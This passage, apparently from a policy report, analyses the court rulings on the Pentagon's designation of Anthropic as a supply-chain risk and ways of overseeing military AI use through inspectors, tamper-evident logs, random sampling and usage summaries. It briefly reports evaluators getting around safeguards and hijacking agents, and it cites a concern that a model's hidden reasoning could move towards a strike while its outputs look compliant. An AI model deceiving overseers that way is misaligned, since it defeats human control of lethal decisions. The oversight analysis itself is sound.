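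The courts also seem to have viewed Anthropic's restrictions differently, with the San Francisco court treating them as purely contractual and the Washington court treating them as encoded in Claude itself. Both views can be partly right, but neither finding establishes how far Anthropic's training enforces the two red lines.

The majority considered the department's procedural omissions harmless, because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" the secretary's decision. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's account of a decision by the same court five weeks earlier. That case concerned Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the department had labelled a "Chinese military company". The judges there would not presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

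Judge Henderson dissented, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but that would have been a reason to join the majority, and Anthropic relies on her dissent in its petition. The vote did not split along party lines, since all three judges are Republican appointees. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and the first President Bush appointed Henderson.

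| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might covertly sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's influence over new versions | No different from other vendors', and the department tests each version | A reasonable ground for concern |
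| Lack of notice and a chance to reply | Unconstitutional, and it may have changed the result | Harmless |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Rejected |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two results can coexist because the laws differ. The judges' statements about retaliation are harder to reconcile, since the judges were looking at the same officials, the same weekend and largely the same posts.

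### What remains in force

The designation under the 2018 law still stands, and The Vanguard USA reports that it blocks defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the department. Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is not in force, and government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that he had no legal basis for it. A contractor can therefore use Claude in work for a bank or a hospital without breaking any order. Civilian agencies can also buy it, because Judge Lin's ruling covers the agencies that carried out the president's order.

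Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

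The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed pro-executive panel rulings. This is an informed guess, because three cases is a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare.

The position in San Francisco is less clear. The government appealed the preliminary injunction on 2 April, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment. The November reports on the dispute in Freedom Bunker and Adevărul don't mention an appeal from the August ruling, but they are short, so this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

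### Which refusals are still safe

A developer that refuses the department's terms can always lose the contract. It may also risk exclusion, depending on how it refuses and which law the department uses. The table is based on the reasoning in the two rulings, but several entries are inferences about situations neither court considered.

| What the developer does | Risk of exclusion under the 2010 law, as Judge Lin reads it | Risk of exclusion under the 2018 law, as the majority reads it |
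|---|---|---|
| Declines military work, and no defence contractor uses its model | None | Very low |
| Criticises the department in public | None for the criticism itself | Low, unless it also restricts its model |
| Asks how the military used its model | None if it only asks | Unclear |
| Restricts use by contract alone | None if it does so openly | Real |
| Trains the model to refuse some military tasks | Low if it does so openly | High |
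| Runs a safety stack that can block requests | Low if the contract allows it | High, on the wording |

The D.C. Circuit ruling in the right-hand column matters more because every challenge under the 2018 law goes to that court. The majority's reading therefore applies to all developers unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other judges do not have to follow Judge Lin's reading of the 2010 law. An official who wanted to exclude a second developer would now use the 2018 law and prepare the paperwork more carefully.

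Avoiding the Pentagon may not protect a developer either. Many defence contractors use commercial models to write code and documents. If Michael's argument on CNBC is right, a developer whose ordinary terms forbid weapons development is a supply-chain risk once those contractors depend on it, even if it has never sold the department anything. The majority did not have to go that far, because Anthropic had been supplying the department's own systems.

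A refusal that rests only on contract terms is the hardest case to judge. The developer could argue that selling a product on conditions, without altering it, is not manipulation in any ordinary sense. But a developer would be unwise to rely on that distinction, because "control" is a broad word and, according to CNA, the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses.

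The earlier example shows how these rulings affect bargaining. In it, signing did the developer 12 units of harm and leaving did it 5, but the government could add another 25 to the harm of leaving by scaring off the developer's other customers. If *p* is the chance that the government excludes the developer and wins in court, leaving does 5 + 25*p* units of harm on average. The developer does better to leave only if *p* is below 7/25, or 28 per cent. Judge Lin's ruling against the wider ban reduces the additional harm. If that harm falls from 25 to 10, the developer does better to leave as long as *p* is below 70 per cent. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes leaving riskier because it raises *p*.

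Neither court considered a developer that runs its own safety stack, as OpenAI says it does. Such a developer would have a weaker defence in one respect. Anthropic could show that it had no way to interfere with a running model, but a company that operates classifiers on a classified network can use them to block requests. Under the 2010 law, it could still argue that it acts openly and with the department's agreement, which is the opposite of sabotage. The 2018 law, on the majority's reading, covers those who "arrange, operate, or control", which comes close to describing what a developer does when it runs a safety stack.

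The department could hardly exclude a company just for running safeguards that both had agreed to in a contract. Exclusion would become a risk if the two sides later disagreed about a blocked request and the department decided the safeguards were stopping work it had paid for. A developer can reduce that risk by promising to adjust its filters whenever the government asks, as Google reportedly has, but then the government decides what the filters block.

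## Checks that do not rely on the developer

A developer that adjusts its filters whenever the government asks can no longer use them to check on the government. Some critics would not object to losing this check, because they think a private company should not police a military and has a stake in what it reports about the risks of its own product.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base this argument on the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought that engineers should estimate how likely a technology was to kill people, and that society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit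 for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have set their own limits instead, and use the fear of an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards.

By Starr's standard, Anthropic could properly say how often Claude would fail in an autonomous weapon, but not decide how many failures were too many. The standard also counts against the Pentagon, because Hegseth's memo accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed, and Congress never voted on that trade. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is internal policy and not a statute. She adds that OpenAI and the department agreed on their safeguards without congressional oversight.

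An independent checker would need to see how people use a model, understand the model well enough to interpret that use, have the power to stop a use, and answer to someone other than the officials it checks. No existing body meets all four conditions.

### Who else could know

The department's own testers are the obvious people to check models independently of the developers, because they know what the military wants a model for. They have told the public little about their work. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that in 2025 the CDAO would not say whether or how it had vetted the four developers' models before awarding the July contracts. An official cited "risk management practices" and declined to answer follow-up questions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence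 Center, thought officials could describe their testing without revealing anything sensitive. He also said the government could do a lot more if it had the models' weights, but Anthropic said it did not share its own.

The department's most independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests equipment in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the department had recently cut the office in half. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

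Testers can withhold approval, but they finish most of their work before the military starts using the model. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, illustrates the problem with a fictional tool called Raven Assist. A British defence organisation buys it to sort sensor data, and the supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. Analysts gradually come to rely on it closer to live missions. A contractor then feeds its output into another system, where it helps someone decide what task to give a drone. Tests before delivery would not have caught this, because nobody had yet connected the two systems.

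Specialist government evaluators, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, know more about the models themselves. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access to models and safeguards over about a year. OpenAI's work with CAISI uncovered two flaws in an OpenAI agent that the company's engineers had at first thought harmless. Combined with a known hijacking technique, the flaws let an attacker take over another user's agent half the time. Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system after evaluators found a way around it.

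So an outsider can understand a model well enough to surprise its maker. But the evaluators were testing commercial products for ways to abuse them, and CyberScoop describes no work on classified military systems. Cleared evaluators could run similar tests on a classified network, but testing the model would tell them little about how analysts later used it.

The department's inspector general could learn much about actual use. By law the office can demand records and question staff, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In the river-crossing example, its investigators could ask the analyst why she wanted the answer. They would probably need specialists to explain the model. They can recommend changes but not order them, and the secretary can block an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed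 the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Courts can order the government to stop, but somebody has to sue first, and people under secret surveillance rarely know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that it affected them. The Intercept's freedom-of-information suit produced hundreds of pages of contract papers, but the government may withhold classified information, so such suits are more likely to reveal contracts than prompts.

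Congress controls the department's budget, and some of its committees can receive classified information. Most of what it knows comes from the department, so its oversight depends heavily on what the law requires the department to report.

| Who | Sees actual use? | Understands the model? | Can stop a use? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department's testers | Planned use; actual use only if they return after deployment | Partly, often without the weights | Yes, by refusing approval | The secretary; the operational test office also reports to Congress |
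| CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Not as far as is publicly known | Better than other outsiders | No | Civilian ministries |
| Inspector general | Yes, unless the secretary blocks the inquiry | Only with specialist help | No | The secretary and Congress |
| Congress | Mostly what the department reports | Little | Yes, through laws and money | Voters |
| Courts and freedom-of-information suits | Fragments, after the event | Only through the parties' evidence | Courts can, once somebody sues | Higher courts |

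An inspector general with CAISI's evaluators on the team would meet most of the conditions. Neither body is publicly known to have proposed this.

### What Congress requires

The annual defence act now in force contains many provisions on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Under Section 1061, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees which weapon a waiver of Directive 3000.09 covers, the reason for it and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the section covers legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

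These reports reveal little about language models. If a model proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the department probably needs no waiver and so has nothing to report. The department also writes the directive, so if it relaxes a rule in the rewrite President Trump ordered in June 2026, it will need fewer waivers and Congress will receive fewer reports.

Other sections of the act cover more of what a developer would want to know. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track qualities such as the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of the AI it buys or builds. Section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk, and section 1533 directs the department to create a framework for assessing AI. But the agencies would be judging themselves, and Lawfare mentions no duty to share the results with a supplier.

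The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would go further. Liang reports that it would require autonomous and AI-enabled weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang notes that some rival bills were more specific about domestic surveillance. The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom, though a House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents.

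Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require stricter reporting. The bill covers AI that recommends targets, even if a person makes the decision. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such a system in writing, after ensuring that it kept records good enough for an investigation. The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because this notice would apply only to the first use of a category, the department might be able to add other models for recommending targets without notifying Congress again.

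None of the 2027 proposals was law by mid-November. Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee, which largely adopted a different bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint defence act. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicts that Congress will settle the act and the defence spending bill at the same time. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and in *Defense Readout* (2026) Greenberg Traurig expects Reed to chair the Senate committee from January. He would then be well placed to try again if his provisions failed this year.

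### Logs that a cleared inspector can read

An inspector needs records, and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a log of which model and version the software used, the prompts, the rules they triggered, any human intervention and the outcome. A common way to protect such a log is to put a digital fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one. Altering an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. If the inspector copies the latest fingerprint each evening, which reveals nothing about the operation, nobody can later rewrite that day's records unnoticed.

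The inspector could then read a random sample of requests and question the units about the doubtful ones. If a fraction *f* of requests is forbidden and the inspector reads *n* of them, the chance of coming across at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a military makes 50,000 requests a day, 10 of which belong to a forbidden programme (*f* = 0.0002). An inspector's office that read 500 requests at random each day would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a forbidden one on a given day, and about a 95 per cent chance within 30 days. At two minutes per request, the reading would take 17 hours a day, or a full day's work for two people. But if the military made just one forbidden request, perhaps for a single strike, the office would have only a 1 per cent chance of reading it. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding long-running surveillance than at finding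 one bad decision.

With a classifier, the inspector would find more forbidden requests for the same amount of reading. At the error rates used earlier for OpenAI's safety stack, it would raise about 500 alerts a day, eight of them for forbidden requests. The inspector should still read some requests at random to find abuses that the classifier can't recognise.

Unlike a developer, the inspector can trace a model's answer to what it was used for, but she needs the integrator's records as well as the model's. In the Raven Assist case, she would also have needed the second system's records. She could easily miss a copy of an open-weight model that a unit ran on its own machines without keeping a log.

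Logs also provide little evidence of the model's own reliability. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* warns that a model could produce all the correct confirmations while its hidden reasoning moved towards a strike. The article is about treaties between rival states, which would have to verify how each other's models behave. Checking only what a ministry's own staff asked a model to do is easier, because the prompts record it.

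### Summaries that leave out the operations

A developer could learn about military use without seeing any individual request if software sorted the requests into categories and released only the totals. A summary might show that 40 per cent of requests were for drafting and translation, 5 per cent for maintenance and 2 per cent for proposing targets. Anthropic could have learned from such figures that the military was using Claude for targeting, without learning where.

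As with Claude Gov's risk scores, the department could delay releasing the totals to protect its operations. It might also round them and merge small categories, but that would hide small abuses. The forbidden programme in the example makes about 300 requests a month, which could disappear if the department rounded its totals to the nearest thousand.

Sorting errors are a bigger problem. The military in the example sends 1.5 million requests a month. If the software wrongly labels 1 per cent of them as surveillance of Americans, the summary will show about 15,000 such requests even if there are none. Another 300 real ones would make no visible difference. The department could also choose a vague label, such as "pattern analysis", that covers both permitted and forbidden work.

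An inspector could check the labels. If she read 300 randomly chosen requests labelled "foreign intelligence" and found no surveillance of Americans, she could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that less than about 1 per cent of requests with that label involved it. The two methods are more useful together because the summary covers all the requests and the inspector checks whether its labels mean what they appear to mean.

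No defence department is publicly known to have opened its AI logs to an outside inspector for this purpose, or to send developers summaries of this kind. Military systems presumably keep logs for security reasons, and Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores. The blacked-out oversight section of OpenAI's contract may provide for something similar.

### Proposals for buying differently

Goussac and Boulanin think governments should use the current push for faster procurement to carry out their promises on responsible AI. They want officials to question whether they need an AI system, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Closer contact with suppliers could help officials think through whether they need a system, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that it could also let industry shape what the military asks for.

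They also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods. A developer would know the standards it had to meet before it trained a model. Publication would also partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West, because legislators and the public can argue about an error rate once they know what it is.

General-purpose models fit these proposals poorly. Many of the principles that Goussac and Boulanin review require an AI system to have explicit, well-defined uses, whereas a department buys a large language model partly because it can do almost anything. International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but it doesn't define "new" or "weapon". A language model that summarises reports may never get such a review, even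 if the military later uses it to choose targets. (The United States has not ratified the protocol.)

Britain has built one of the tools that such reforms would need. The Ministry of Defence launched its AI Model Arena as a pilot in November 2025, with the British company Advai, and Hogan Lovells reports that it went live in March 2026. Suppliers can run their models on it against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This gives the ministry its own evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on suppliers' marketing claims. But the Arena tests models before deployment, so it has the same weakness as other early testing. Hogan Lovells advises both sides to agree early on logs, access permissions and a way of handling disputes, and to test them in practice.

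Wei and Shu start from the opposite worry, that the supplier has too much influence over the military. A supplier can write refusals into a model, change it in an update, threaten to withdraw it or keep its workings hidden. Officers may also get used to what the model will and won't do, and plan around it. Wei and Shu call the state's ability to keep control of its own decisions "decision sovereignty", and they think a supplier can weaken it without bad intentions.

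One proposed solution is to make models replaceable. State-owned software would choose a model for each task, convert its answer into a common format, apply the state's own limits and pass the result to a person for approval. Buyers would also ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

Wei and Shu present an argument without experimental evidence. They are also promoting a proprietary design and withhold its inner workings, so outsiders can't judge how well it would perform. The design would reduce a developer's bargaining power because the department could switch models more cheaply. It would also leave the log with the military that uses the model, so the log would be an independent check only if someone else were allowed to read it.

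A developer might prefer a barrier to a bare promise. The barrier would prevent a model's output from setting off an attack until an authorised person had approved it. This is close to what Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons, and an inspector could test whether the barrier worked. But the state would own the barrier and could remove it, so the inspector would have to repeat the test.

### What a developer could get from an inspector

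A developer could rely on a security-cleared inspector, much as shareholders rely on an auditor's opinion of accounts they will never see in full. Twice a year, for example, the inspector could tell the developer how many records she had examined, whether any broke an agreed term, and whether the department had fixed the problem. She would not need to name a unit or an operation.

A report that finds no breaches should still state its limits. If the inspector found none in 15,000 randomly sampled requests, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one request in 5,000 was a breach. At 50,000 requests a day, there could still be up to about ten breaches a day. The inspector would be much less likely to miss a programme of that size if they also read the classifier's alerts.

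The arrangement would work only if the inspector chose her own sample and could report unfavourable findings without the unit's permission. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on the meaning of terms such as "domestic surveillance", or the inspector would be left to resolve the dispute over "intentionally". Because the secretary can block an inspector general's inquiry, the developer could ask for a term that treats a missing report as an unfavourable one and lets the developer leave at the next renewal.

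The department should find this easier to accept than letting a supplier's staff read its records, because the inspector would work for the government and the company would have no say in operations. It may also be legally safer for the developer than running its own safety stack, because a company that only receives a report does not "arrange, operate, or control" anything, in the D.C. Circuit's phrase. No court has considered the question, though, and the department could still refuse the arrangement.

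The Senate's proposed repository would count reported failures, and usage summaries would count requests. If the department shared both figures, a developer's engineers could make a first estimate of their model's failure rate in military use. For example, 150 reported failures in 1.5 million requests would be a rate of one in 10,000. The true rate would be higher, because some mistakes would go unreported.
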